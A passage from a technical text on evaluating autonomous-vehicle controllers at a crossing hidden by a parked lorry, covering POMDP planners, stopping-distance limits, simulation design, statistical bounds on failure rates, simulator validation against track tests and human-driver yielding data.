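Thornton traces the problem mainly to how her two pieces of software interact. The prediction horizon gets shorter as the car slows, so at 2 m/s the steering controller was simulating too short a stretch to find a path round the parked vehicle. Uncertainty about the pedestrian added to the difficulty.

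A team that saw only the mobility score might instead conclude that the design gives pedestrians too much weight and that the −50 penalty should be smaller. The car might then get past the lorry, but it would also be more likely to drive when there was reason to suspect that somebody was in the crossing. Setting a minimum length for the prediction horizon could fix the planning problem without changing the rewards. If the car then got round the lorry at a sensible speed, the relative weight of the values was not the cause of the problem.

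If the car got round but still crawled, the observation model and QMDP would be the next possible causes to check. Engineers could find out which was responsible by rerunning the scene with a better observation model, and then with a solver that does not assume perfect knowledge at the next step. Changing everything at once might produce a better car, but it would not show which change had helped.

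The rewards may still need adjusting afterwards. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* reports that choosing suitable reward parameters for its POMDP was difficult.

### A middle course

Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) present another way to set a speed past parked vehicles in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*. They set out the assumptions a car needs when somebody might be about to cross from behind the vehicles, turn those assumptions into a formula for a speed limit that changes as the car moves, and examine the resulting speeds in simulation.

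The stopping-distance equation gives a simpler rule of the same general kind. Let x be the distance to a crossing that the car cannot yet fully see, m the margin, t the delay before the brakes act and a the rate of braking. The highest speed from which the car can stop with the margin intact is

v = √(a²t² + 2a(x − m)) − at

With the values assumed earlier (0.3 s, 5 m/s² and a 1 m margin), the rule gives these limits:

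| Distance to the crossing | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 14 m | 10 m/s |
| 6 m | 5.7 m/s |
| 3 m | 3.2 m/s |
| 2 m | 2 m/s |

When the POMDP's car slowed to 2 m/s, it was still behind the parked vehicle, so the crossing was presumably at least a vehicle's length ahead. If the crossing was 6 m ahead, the car could have been travelling nearly three times as fast and still have stopped in time. On these assumptions, the car slowed more than it had to in order to meet the requirement.

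The rule protects people in the crossing, but not somebody who steps out beside the lorry a few metres before it. Thornton proposes a change to her own controller that could help with this. The controller would check whether the car can safely reach the end of its prediction horizon, rather than a fixed crossing.

The rule also treats every hidden crossing as occupied. On a road where pedestrians are rare, a well-tuned POMDP could go faster and save time on nearly every trip, but the car may be unable to stop when somebody is there. An engineer can calculate how often that would happen. The designers have to decide whether it is acceptable, and they should do so in the conceptualisation rather than leave it to the reward weights.

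### How much the February results can support

The results come from six simulated runs, one for each controller in each scene. That is enough to expose a fault but too few to estimate how often it occurs. The simulated map also lines up with the road, whereas the test vehicle's map lines up with the car and turns with it. Thornton considers this difference minor as long as the path round the parked vehicle curves gently.

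The February paper has no participants and does not use the language of value sensitive design. Thornton writes about safe and illegal manoeuvres, but she names no stakeholders and does not discuss conflicts between their values. Umbrello and Yampolskiy expect an empirical investigation to cover, among other things, the difference between what people say they want from a design and what they care about in practice. The six simulated runs provide no evidence about this difference. The verdicts in the table are also based on values that the controller's designer made explicit only in later work.

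### The controllers designed from values

Thornton and colleagues presented that later work, their first iteration, at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in June 2018. Like the February version, it is a POMDP that acts on a belief about whether a pedestrian is crossing, but it controls the car's acceleration instead of scaling its speed. Their abstract reports no results from the closed-course test, such as stopping distances or a comparison with another controller, and doesn't give the number of runs.

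Thornton's thesis adds a second iteration, which she also tested on a closed course. Knowing what changed between the iterations would be especially useful to an evaluator, since it should show what the team learned from testing the first car. The thesis abstract does not describe that change or report whether the second controller served the values better.

The thesis also covers steering. In another experiment, an automated vehicle had to get past an obstruction on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. The design choice was how much weight to give to following the planned path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law.

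Kapania and colleagues give a fuller description of a POMDP that they credit to Thornton and her value-sensitive framework, although they do not separate the two iterations. It differs from the February controller in most respects:

| | February 2018 | As Kapania and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|---|
| State | Speed, distance, whether a pedestrian is crossing | The same, plus the pedestrian's posture and the previous acceleration command |
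| Action | Scales the desired speed | Sets the acceleration |
| Pedestrian | Appears at random, then stands still | Crossing behaviour based on empirical data |
| Reward | Finishing, yielding, not speeding past the occlusion | Legality, safety, efficiency, smoothness |
| Solver | QMDP | QMDP |

In the later version, the reward terms are named after values, or nearly so, which lets an engineer see which part of the formula is meant to serve which value. The posture variable, which can be distracted, walking or stopped, helps only when the car can see the pedestrian. The June paper refers to an occluded crossing, while the thesis abstract refers only to a pedestrian crossing. The work may therefore have moved on to visible pedestrians, but a difference in wording is weak evidence for that.

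### A comparison on an easier road

Kapania and colleagues programmed their own version of this POMDP, with the posture fixed at "stopped", and compared it with their four-mode controller. Each controller drove 750 simulated crossings. The simulated pedestrians chose random gaps in the traffic, averaging 4 seconds, and the team made sure that some took risky gaps of under 3 seconds. Both controllers kept a safe distance from the pedestrian in every run.

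This is far more data than the six February runs, but the task was easier. The car could always detect the pedestrian, the speed limit was 4.5 m/s (about 16 km/h), and the brakes acted without delay. At the simulation's maximum braking of 9 m/s², a car stops in 1.1 m from that speed, compared with 5.6 m from 10 m/s. The result is weak evidence of how the controller would perform when a lorry hides the pedestrian, and it comes from a re-implementation, not the software Thornton used on the closed course.

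The four-mode controller is easier to check against the law. It must be able to follow the yielding laws of all 50 US states, which differ. In California, the car must take account of a pedestrian anywhere in the crossing, while in Louisiana it must do so only if the pedestrian is in the car's half. The program handles this difference with a single number that marks where the relevant part of the crossing ends, and a tester can look up that number.

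Reading the program also reveals a questionable choice. In the riskiest simulated runs, a pedestrian stepped out from the near side when the car was 1.25 to 1.75 seconds away. The car could not stop by its stopping point, so it sped up and drove through the crossing, staying at least 2 m to the side of the pedestrian. Kapania and colleagues treat this as safe, but it would count as a legality failure under the test plan for the hidden crossing, because the car entered the crossing with a pedestrian in it.

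They justify speeding up partly by the risk of being hit from behind and partly by a lack of room to stop before the crossing. But the car in their simulation seems to have had enough room. The program compares the braking distance with the distance to the stopping point, which is 5 m before the crossing. A car that had just reached the stopping point at 4.5 m/s could brake hard and stop nearly 4 m before the crossing. At 10 m/s it could not stop before the crossing, so the rule makes more sense on a faster road than on the one they simulated.

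Kapania and colleagues then ran the four-mode controller on a research vehicle with a virtual pedestrian. They did not test it with a hidden pedestrian, and one of their requirements suggests that it would do badly in that case. To keep traffic moving, the car must wait until a pedestrian starts to cross before it yields. That is reasonable when the car can see everyone near the crossing, but if a lorry hid the pedestrian, the car would stay at full speed until the pedestrian came into view. At 10 m/s, it needs 13 m to stop, given the delay and braking assumed for the hidden crossing.

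## Simulation: building the runs and reading the data

Evaluators need far more than the six runs in Thornton's February paper to estimate how often a controller would leave a car stuck or put a pedestrian at risk. In simulation, they can cheaply run hundreds or thousands of approaches to the hidden crossing without hurting anyone. The meaning of the results depends on which scenes the team chose and how the simulated pedestrians behave.

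### Choosing the scenes

Evaluators first list what can differ from one run to the next. At the hidden crossing, this includes whether anyone is there, where they stand, when they step out, how fast they move and whether they change their mind halfway. It also includes the lorry's size and position, the road's grip and the errors in the car's sensors. The evaluators give each of these a range, and the computer draws new values for every run.

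Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, publish their ranges in detail. In their simulation, a car approaches a large roadside obstacle at 10 m/s, and a pedestrian is behind it. Their planner uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent picks actions that serve its preferences and also reduce its uncertainty. Unlike QMDP, it therefore places a value on edging out to get a better view. The simulated pedestrians come in five types:

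| Type | What the pedestrian does | Distance of the car when they start |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | Alternates between moving and pausing | 15–25 m |
| Deceptive | Starts slowly, then speeds up when the car is 4–8 m away | 15–25 m |
| Turning back | Retreats when the car is 4–8 m away | 15–25 m |
| Sudden stop | Halts in the road | 15–20 m |
| Sudden appearance | Rushes out | 10–15 m |

Their top speeds range from 4 to 8 m/s, a run to a sprint, whereas Kapania and colleagues' pedestrians walked at 1.2 m/s. With the braking values assumed earlier, a car still travelling at 10 m/s needs 13 m to stop, so it could not stop in time in more than half of the sudden appearances. A controller can pass those runs only by slowing beforehand or steering around the pedestrian.

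A set like this is good at finding faults, but most pedestrians don't behave this way, so its failure rate is not the rate to expect on a street. To estimate the street rate, the team also has to know how common each situation is. Suppose that nobody is there on 95 per cent of approaches to a hidden crossing, somebody walks across on 4.9 per cent, and somebody runs across on 0.1 per cent. If the controller hits 0.1 per cent of the walkers and 20 per cent of the runners, it will hit somebody about once in 4,000 approaches, and four-fifths of the people it hits will be runners.

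If the team sampled 3,000 runs by frequency alone, only about three would contain a runner. A better method is to measure the failure rate in a separate set of several hundred runs that each contain a runner, then multiply it by how often runners occur. That frequency has to come from observing real crossings, because the simulator cannot supply it.

The frequency set also includes crossings with no pedestrian, and leaving them out can make caution seem to have no drawback. Chen and colleagues' planner starts each run with a set probability that somebody is behind the obstacle. When they raised this probability from 0 to 80 per cent, collisions fell from 75 per cent of runs to 5.3 per cent, while the average successful run lengthened from 6.4 to 8.7 seconds. But every run seems to have had a pedestrian in it, so a high starting probability was nearly always right. Where most lorries hide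 nobody, the same setting could delay the occupants by a couple of seconds at each one, and none of the runs measured that delay.

Sensor errors also need care because they tend to persist. A detector that misses someone because of their dark coat will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later. A simulator that draws an independent error at every step will therefore make the sensors look better than they are. For example, if a detector misses 5 per cent of visible pedestrians, such a simulator will give three misses in a row a probability of only 1 in 8,000.

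The team should keep its test scenes separate from its tuning scenes, since otherwise it may be measuring how well it fitted the controller to those scenes. New random draws from the same five pedestrian types are only a weak test of whether the controller works beyond the tuning scenes. Holding back a whole pedestrian type, or even a whole simulator, is a better test. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, collects its closed-loop practice drives in one simulator and tests the result in that simulator and two others.

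Chen and colleagues report the same figures for their chosen setting in their trials of different settings and in the comparison with rival planners, so they probably used the same runs for both. They didn't pick the setting with the fewest collisions, which limits how much this reuse could bias the comparison in their planner's favour.

### Choosing the comparators

Whether a collision rate of 5 per cent is good or bad depends on how difficult the scenes are. Evaluators need something to compare it with, and what they learn depends on the comparison they choose.

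An oracle, which has perfect information, gives the cost of not seeing. Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues, in *Improved Occlusion Scenario Coverage with a POMDP-based Behavior Planner*, include one in a test at a crossing that a parked vehicle partly hides. Their own planner imagines "phantom" pedestrians at the edge of what it can see. At each step, the probability that one emerges is

P = min(P_place + P_view, 1)

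The first term is higher near places such as crossings and bus stops. The second is u/L, where u is the number of metres that have just come into view and L is the length assumed to contain one person on average. If L is 50 m and the car's next move uncovers 2 m, this term adds 4 per cent. The reward function deducts 100,000 points for hitting a real road user and 10,000 for hitting a phantom.

In the test, two pedestrians walk out, one at 1.0 m/s and the other at 1.5 m/s, which is faster than the 1.25 m/s the planner assumes. The oracle slows down and moves off as soon as the pedestrians have left its path. The planner creeps forward, stops 20 seconds into the run, and waits until they have left the road entirely, because people crossing can hide others coming the opposite way. Both cars yield, so in this test the planner's limited view mostly causes delay.

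Zhang and colleagues also run a planner that assumes somebody will always emerge from the hidden area at the highest allowed speed. It never gets past the parked vehicle. This shows that a planner can fail in the scene by being too cautious, which a test with only the oracle would not establish. However, they report only speed profiles for three scenes and give no failure rates.

Evaluators can also measure how much an obstructed view contributes to collisions by removing the obstruction and changing nothing else. *OnCue* (2026) generates dangerous scenes and runs a planner in each of them with and without the occlusion. In one set of 53 pedestrian tests, a simple planner called IDM-base collided every time with the occlusion and in 22.6 per cent of the tests without it. In 43 cyclist tests, the collision rate without the occlusion was 34.9 per cent. The collisions that still happen without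 the occlusion must have another cause, such as a planner that reacts badly or a scene in which a collision is unavoidable.

A simple baseline shows whether a complicated controller is worth using. Chen and colleagues' baseline, which slows to a fixed low speed near the obstacle, collided in 41.3 per cent of runs, compared with 5.3 per cent for active inference. This comparison covers only one rule at one speed, and a slower setting would probably have collided less and taken longer. A fairer test would run the baseline at several speeds, including the speed limit derived from the stopping distance, and check whether any of them matched the active inference planner on both collisions and time.

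Engineers can test whether part of a controller is responsible for an improvement by switching that part off. Chen and colleagues' planner includes a step, missing from Thornton's February model, that stops its belief in a hidden pedestrian from fading while the obstacle still blocks the view. In an example run without the step, the belief fell to zero, and the car accelerated and hit the pedestrian. With the step, the car slowed and got past safely. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) makes a similar comparison on wheeled robots at a blind crossing. The version that ignores hidden areas reacts too late and collides, while the full version steers away before it detects anything.

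Human drivers set the current norm, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues include them. This omission matters because people also struggle with hidden road users. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) cites collision reports in which neither automated nor human-driven vehicles avoided the crash. A team could test volunteers on the same scenes in a driving simulator. The resulting norm would only describe how people drive, which may include speeding past parked lorries, so matching it would not be enough to meet the legality requirement.

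### Giving every controller the same scenes

Suppose a team tests two controllers, A and B, in 1,000 scenes each. A collides in 50 and B in 35, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If each controller was tested on its own random set of scenes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to 3.3 points. B may be better, or its scenes may have been easier.

Now suppose that both controllers drove the same 1,000 scenes, with this result:

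| | B collides | B does not collide |
|---|---|---|
| **A collides** | 33 | 17 |
| **A does not collide** | 2 | 948 |

The totals are unchanged, but the interval narrows to about 0.7 to 2.3 points. The 33 scenes in which both controllers collide and the 948 in which both succeed contribute nothing to the difference. B did better in 17 of the remaining 19. If the controllers were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

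Running both controllers on the same scenes also helps engineers decide what to examine next. They can run the oracle on the 33 scenes in which both controllers collided. If it collides too, the collision was probably unavoidable. They can then study the two scenes in which only B collided, since these may reveal a fault that the improvement introduced.

Evaluators need to define what counts as "the same scene" when the pedestrian responds to the car. In Chen and colleagues' study, pedestrians start moving when the car comes within a certain distance, so a slow car and a fast car are equally far away when the pedestrian starts, but they reach that point at different times. If the pedestrian started at a fixed time instead, a fast car might already have gone by. Either rule is reasonable, but different driving will score well under each. Evaluators should fix the pedestrian's characteristics,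 the starting rule and the sequence of sensor errors before the run, and report which starting rule they used.

### How many runs are enough

A controller that never fails in testing may still fail one time in a hundred. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, this comes to 0.049, or just under 5 per cent. After 300 clean runs, a team can therefore reject any failure rate above about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A convenient approximation for the upper bound is 3/n, so a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean runs. Failures raise the bound:

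| Failures | Upper bound after 300 runs | Upper bound after 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

Kapania and colleagues' 750 clean runs for each controller put an upper bound of 0.4 per cent on its collision rate. Chen and colleagues' planner never hit the pedestrian who suddenly appears, but their standard errors imply about 120 runs of each type, so its true collision rate could be as high as 2.5 per cent. Even a bound of 0.1 per cent would be weak assurance for a fleet, because cars that met 10,000 such pedestrians a day could still hit up to ten of them.

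The formula requires independent runs, and rerunning one scene does not produce many independent scenes. Kollarčík and Hanzálek (2024), in *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections*, ran 50 simulations for each combination of settings at a roundabout and at a junction. Fifty runs without a failure give a bound of about 6 per cent. But the other vehicles followed recorded paths, so the repetitions mostly varied the measurement noise and the planner's random sampling. The bound therefore applies to that encounter, not to roundabouts in general.

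For the same reason, adding runs cannot reveal a problem that depends on something the team left out of the simulator. If every simulated pedestrian is an adult, 3,000 clean runs set no upper limit on how often the car would hit a child.

Some researchers try to prove safety instead of testing sampled scenarios. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* aims for trajectories that provably avoid collisions with hidden road users who obey the rules. *OcclusionCBF* proves collision avoidance for every hidden motion that its prediction covers, under its stated assumptions. Such a proof covers rare cases that sampling would miss, but evaluators still have to check whether real people behave as the proof assumes, since a child who runs into the road after a ball may well not.

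### What the averages leave out

Chen and colleagues compared their planner with three others over 600 runs. The reactive planner does not account for the hidden area until somebody appears. PPO-LSTM learned by trial and error in simulation.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Average time, successful runs | Average closest distance, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 82.2% | 6.5 s | 3.1 m |
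| Fixed low speed | 41.3% | 7.8 s | 3.0 m |
| PPO-LSTM | 27.5% | 4.2 s | 4.1 m |
| Active inference | 5.3% | 8.7 s | 3.9 m |

In the last column, PPO-LSTM appears to keep the greatest distance from pedestrians, even though it hits more than a quarter of them. The average covers only successful runs, so a planner's average improves when its near misses become collisions. Counting each collision as a distance of zero gives about 3.0 m for PPO-LSTM and 3.7 m for active inference, which reverses the order. A safety measure should therefore include runs that end in a collision.

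The 5.3 per cent is an average over five types of pedestrian in equal numbers. The planner hit none of those who suddenly appeared, 0.8 per cent of those who stopped in the road, 3.3 per cent of the hesitant, 7.5 per cent of those who turned back and 15 per cent of the deceptive ones. Deceptive pedestrians therefore account for more than half of the collisions, which the mean alone would not show.

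It might also miss a remedy. The planner's hypothetical pedestrians include some that surge, reverse or freeze. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of these from 30 to 80 per cent, the collision rate with deceptive pedestrians fell from 15 to 1.7 per cent, and the average successful run with them lengthened from 8.7 to 10.4 seconds. With pedestrians who turn back, the collision rate rose from 7.5 to 9.2 per cent, but with about 120 runs in each group that could be chance.

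Stopping margins need the same treatment. If 99 runs end with a margin of 3 m and one with 10 cm, the mean is 2.97 m, yet the controller has failed a requirement to keep at least 1 m in every run. Evaluators should report the smallest margin, the number of runs below the threshold and the spread of margins in the other runs. The smallest margin tends to shrink as the number of runs grows, because more runs give more chances of a bad scene, so it is comparable only between controllers tested in the same number of runs.

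The definition of a failure can matter as much as the number of failures. Chen and colleagues record a collision when the distance between car and pedestrian falls below 1 m. If they measure from the bodywork, some near misses count as collisions. If they measure from the centre of the car, which is 4.5 m long, a pedestrian could be touching the front bumper and still not count as hit.

This study doesn't measure several of the values in the plan for the hidden crossing. It counts a run as a success if there is no collision, so a car that swerves past somebody in the road scores as well as one that stops for them, and legality goes untested. Nor does it measure the occupants' comfort, because the metrics leave out how hard the car brakes or swerves. Chen and colleagues plan studies with people on comfort and social acceptability, but nobody has yet asked pedestrians how it feels when the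 car steers around them.

Zhang (2024), in *Efficient and Anticipatory Behavior Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, treats legality separately from safety. One module checks planned driving against a formal safety model, and another monitors compliance with the rule that traffic from the right goes first. Evaluators could also score the two separately in their runs, but they should write their own monitor, for the same reason that they shouldn't score a controller with its own reward function.

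### Whether simulated road users behave like real ones

A simulator can get its road users from recordings or from a model. Recorded road users move as real people did, but they do not react to the car under test. Suppose a pedestrian in the recording stepped out because the driver had stopped. If the new controller keeps going, the simulated pedestrian will still step out, and the log will show a collision that a real pedestrian might have avoided. Conversely, if the recorded pedestrian waited for a fast car to pass, the simulated one will still wait even when the controller has stopped to let them cross.

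Kollarčík and Hanzálek accept recorded traffic because their car replaces a vehicle that had to yield, so their car is the one that should react. This argument partly applies to the hidden crossing. A pedestrian behind a lorry can't respond to a car they haven't seen, but once they reach the lorry's edge, the pedestrian and the car can see each other and both may react.

Modelled road users do react, in whatever way the model specifies. *PedSUMO* (Colley, Czymmeck and colleagues, 2024) simulates pedestrians who may step out in front of an automated vehicle that has priority. For each pedestrian, it multiplies a base probability of crossing by factors for such things as waiting time, street width and vehicle size, then compares the result with a random number to decide whether the pedestrian crosses. Colley and colleagues based the factors on published research where they could, but warn that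 some may be educated guesses. A simulation like this can show what would follow if the guesses were right, but not whether they are right.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022), in *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, propose testing such models against recorded human behaviour in three steps:

1. Select comparable situations from recordings of natural traffic, preferably recordings that the drivers did not know about.
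2. Check whether the model chooses the same manoeuvre as the human, such as changing lanes or staying behind.
3. Where the manoeuvre is plausible, check whether the model carries it out as people do, with similar gaps and timing.

They keep the last two steps separate because a single error score can hide an absurd prediction. A simulated car can hit a vehicle in the next lane and still have a small error, because it may be only a metre or so from the path the human took.

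In their case study, Siebinga and colleagues examined a model that an earlier automated-driving controller used to predict nearby drivers. The model assumes that each driver maximises a reward with four terms, for speed, lane-keeping, staying on the road and avoiding collisions, and the weights are inferred from a recording. They took 5,581 lane changes from drone footage of German motorways, and the fitting procedure worked for 3,279 of them. They then put each fitted model back into the scene it was fitted to and gave it the exact future movements of the surrounding vehicles.

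All the human drivers had changed lanes safely. The models did so in 40.2 per cent of cases, collided in 26.7 per cent, left the road in 15.0 per cent and stayed in their lane in 18.1 per cent. When the models changed lanes, their average time gap to the vehicle ahead was 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 seconds for the human drivers.

Much of the trouble came from the shape of the collision term, which penalises closeness to another vehicle within a zone of fixed size. When a human driver entered that zone to change lanes, the procedure could fit the manoeuvre only by treating the driver as caring little about collisions. The resulting model stayed in its lane and drove into the vehicle in front.

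The models had every advantage, so their failure is strong evidence against them. It is not evidence against driver models in general, because each of these models learned from a single lane change and planned only a fifth of a second ahead. Siebinga and colleagues also did not measure how the errors would affect a controller.

The same method would suit simulated pedestrians. Evaluators could record people at real crossings with parked vehicles, check whether simulated pedestrians wait, cross or turn back when the real ones did, and then compare walking speeds and accepted gaps. A simulated pedestrian that always crosses at 1.2 m/s would fail the manoeuvre check whenever the real person stopped halfway.

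No pedestrian model will match people perfectly, so it also helps to check how much the result depends on the model. Neither PPO-LSTM nor active inference hit any of the pedestrians who suddenly appeared, so a test with only that type would have shown a tie. The large gap between the two planners appears only with other pedestrians. If the ranking of two controllers changes from one plausible pedestrian model to another, we can't tell from the simulation which is safer.

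### Controllers learned from data

The controllers discussed so far at the hidden crossing have rules or rewards that an engineer can read. An end-to-end controller is a neural network that turns camera images more or less directly into a planned path or driving commands. Many of these networks learn by imitating recorded driving, so they have no hand-written reward to inspect and no line of code that gives yielding priority over speed. Evaluators have to infer from such a controller's behaviour which values it realises.

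The easiest way to observe that behaviour is an open-loop test. The network receives recorded images and outputs a path, which evaluators score, often by its distance from the path the human driver took. The car does not follow the network's path. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along that path and then generates the images the car would record from its new position.

The difference between open-loop and closed-loop testing is large at a hidden crossing. If a network approaches the lorry slightly too fast, an open-loop test puts it back in the human driver's position for the next image, so the error never builds up. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as one of four reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. Open-loop scores also tend to penalise sensible paths that differ from the recorded one, and the tests usually don't include responses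 from other road users. Closed-loop results depend on details of the simulator and on chance events that recordings may not contain.

The common benchmarks lie between these extremes, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. In the first version of NAVSIM, the network plans once and the simulator follows that plan for a few seconds, while the scene does not react to the car. The second version adds a stage with synthetic images that depend on what the car did in the first stage. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop, with traffic that reacts, but it runs in CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine. AlpaSim produces more realistic images by reconstructing real scenes, but in *Lao Siji*'s tests the other road users replay their recorded movements, so "closed-loop" can mean only that the car's own view updates as it moves.

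Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DriveE2E* that tests in CARLA usually rely on manually configured traffic, which may not resemble real traffic. They instead rebuild real driving scenes from complex urban intersections in the simulator.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares the published open-loop scores of eight driving methods on NAVSIM with their closed-loop results on Bench2Drive. The overall scores ranked the methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, although some methods changed places. NAVSIM's progress score had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop success, but its collision score had a correlation of only 0.45, which could easily arise by chance with eight methods. On this evidence, an evaluator should not use an open-loop collision score to predict how safely a network will drive.

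Some of that disagreement is about values. Methods that gave up progress for safety ranked highly on NAVSIM but did worse on Bench2Drive, which penalises slow driving and running out of time. NAVSIM's first score combines collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress, comfort and time to collision, and the second version adds items such as traffic lights and lane-keeping. Although the network may have no hand-written reward, the benchmark has one, with weights chosen by its designers. A team testing the hidden crossing should read each part of the score separately and set its own threshold for it.

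Simulation also lets researchers test the network by changing one thing at a time. If the car drives past the empty crossing at the same speed with and without the lorry, it is not responding to the blind spot, whatever its overall score. If it slows as much for a lorry beside an ordinary stretch of road as for one beside a crossing, it may have learned to avoid large vehicles rather than people who might be hidden behind them.

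These checks are worth running even when the answer seems obvious. *OnCue* varies the timing of its scenes, presumably by changing how long the planner has after the hidden road user comes into view. When this time increased from 1 to 3 seconds in the same cyclist situations, the collision rate fell by 49.5 percentage points for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, but rose by 18.3 points for LatentDriver, a learned planner.

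## Test tracks and road records

Every stopping margin from a simulation depends on the delay and braking rate entered into it. A team can measure both by testing the real car on a closed course, a private road without public traffic, like the one Thornton and colleagues used.

### What a closed course adds

The delay in braking includes the time the sensors take to scan, the computer takes to decide and the brakes take to build up pressure. The braking rate depends on the tyres, the surface and the car's load. Real sensors can also behave in ways the simulator's developers did not expect. For example, a lidar might detect a pedestrian's feet under a lorry, while a simulator that models the lorry as a solid box would not.

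The stand-in for the pedestrian also affects what a team learns. Kapania and colleagues simulated the pedestrian in software, so their road runs tested the computer and the brakes but not whether the sensors could detect a pedestrian. A soft dummy on a moving platform tests the sensors as well and puts nobody at risk.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's Mcity track. The system showed 6 of the 14 competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. They also found previously unknown weaknesses in how the software handled dangerous situations.

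Track tests give poor estimates of failure rates. Even thirty runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. A dummy also makes the same programmed movements whatever the car does, and rare events occur only if testers think to stage them. Track tests are more useful for checking whether the results of thousands of simulated runs can be trusted.

### Checking a simulation against the track

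One way to make that check is to compare the car's speed profile, meaning its speed at each point of the approach, in both settings:

1. Brake the real car from several speeds, on dry and wet surfaces, and enter the measured delay and braking rate into the simulator.
2. Stop adjusting the simulator, and choose scenes that played no part in the adjustment.
3. Decide how much disagreement is acceptable before driving them.
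4. Drive each scene several times and simulate it many times, with the lorry in the same place and the same rule for when the pedestrian starts.
5. Plot speed against distance to the crossing. On a plot against time, a car that merely set off half a second late would seem to disagree everywhere.
6. Compare where braking begins, the speed close to the crossing and the smallest stopping margin, including how much each varies between runs.

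The acceptable disagreement should come from the requirement. At 10 m/s, with the delay of 0.3 s and braking of 5 m/s² assumed earlier, small errors in the simulator add up to this much stopping distance:

| The real car's value | Extra stopping distance |
|---|---|
| Delay of 0.5 s, not 0.3 s | 2.0 m |
| Braking of 4.5 m/s², not 5 m/s² | 1.1 m |
| Speed of 10.5 m/s, not 10 m/s | 1.2 m |

Any one of these uses up the whole 1 m margin. To keep the error from speed alone below half a metre, the simulated and measured speeds must agree to within about 0.2 m/s when braking starts.

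An average over the whole approach can hide a serious mismatch. Suppose the two speed profiles agree over the first 54 m of the 60 m approach, but the real car is 2 m/s faster over the last 6 m before the crossing. The root-mean-square error, a common measure of fit, is only about 0.6 m/s. But if the simulated car is travelling at 5.7 m/s with 6 m to go, the highest speed that keeps the margin, the real car is travelling at 7.7 m/s and needs more than 8 m to stop.

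When the profiles disagree, engineers can feed the commands recorded on the track into the simulated car. If its speed still differs from the measured speed, the model of the brakes or tyres is wrong. If the speeds match, the engineers should compare the simulated sensor readings with the recorded ones.

### Human drivers at the same kind of crossing

Neither kind of test shows how well people manage the same situation. Gopalswamy, Saripalli and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Human-Machine Communication in the Context of Autonomous Vehicles*, report a US field study that recorded human drivers meeting pedestrians. Ten people each made eight drives in a Cadillac with cameras facing the road and the driver, an accelerometer and a connection to the car's own data. (Equipment failure spoiled an eleventh driver's recordings.) The drives covered every combination of three conditions:

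- a route on which most crossings had traffic signals, or one on which most did not
- a sign on the car reading "self-driving vehicle", or no sign
- the driver thinking aloud, or driving without special instructions

Analysts then worked through nearly 90 hours of video. They marked an event whenever a pedestrian was within 10 feet (3 m) of a crossing and the car was within 50 feet (15 m) of it. For each of 1,738 events they coded who looked or waved at whom, how the pedestrian responded, whether the driver yielded and what the driver did:

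| Driver's reaction | Events |
|---|---|
| Slowed but kept going | 726 |
| Stopped completely | 413 |
| Interrupted driving, then continued | 319 |
| No reaction | 201 |
| Sped up | 79 |

The analysts recorded that drivers yielded in 1,546 events, or 89 per cent, and failed to yield in the other 192. But drivers sped up or showed no reaction in 280 events, so at least 88 of those events were counted as yields. Some of those cars may already have been standing still. A team comparing an automated car with such data would need the written definition of yielding and would have to apply it to the automated car in the same way.

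Gopalswamy and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each circumstance multiplies the odds of an outcome. The results make sense only if the outcome is failing to yield. On that reading, the odds of failing to yield were 76 times as high when the pedestrian was 5 to 10 feet from the crossing as when the pedestrian was in it. With a stop sign, the odds were about a seventeenth of what they were without one.

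An obstructed view multiplied the odds of yielding by 0.8, but the uncertainty range is about 0.5 to 1.3, so it is unclear from the study whether drivers yield less when something blocks the view. The study would probably also miss the pedestrians who matter most at the hidden crossing, because analysts cannot mark an event for someone who never appears on the video. Evaluators could avoid this problem by extracting the speed of every approach to an obstructed crossing, whether or not anybody was visible, and comparing those speeds with the automated car's.

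Ten drivers are also a small sample, even with 1,738 events between them. Differences between drivers accounted for 15.5 per cent of the variance, so on a rough calculation the events estimate the average driver's yielding rate only about as precisely as 60 independent events would. The 89 per cent is therefore uncertain by about 8 points either way. A larger set of human data for comparison could come from *Identifying built environment factors influencing driver yielding behavior at unsignalized intersections* (2023), which offers an open dataset from Minnesota. It notes that drivers yield less often at uncontrolled crossings than at controlled ones, so the human data should come from the same kind of crossing as the test.

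The team had planned to build a probabilistic model of these encounters from the field data, but the fieldwork took too long, so they based it on earlier research instead. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose hidden state includes whether the pedestrian expects to cross before the car. The car updates its belief about this as the pedestrian moves. The pedestrian also reacts to the car. If the car slows near the crossing, a reckless pedestrian who had expected to wait switches to crossing first with probability 0.9.

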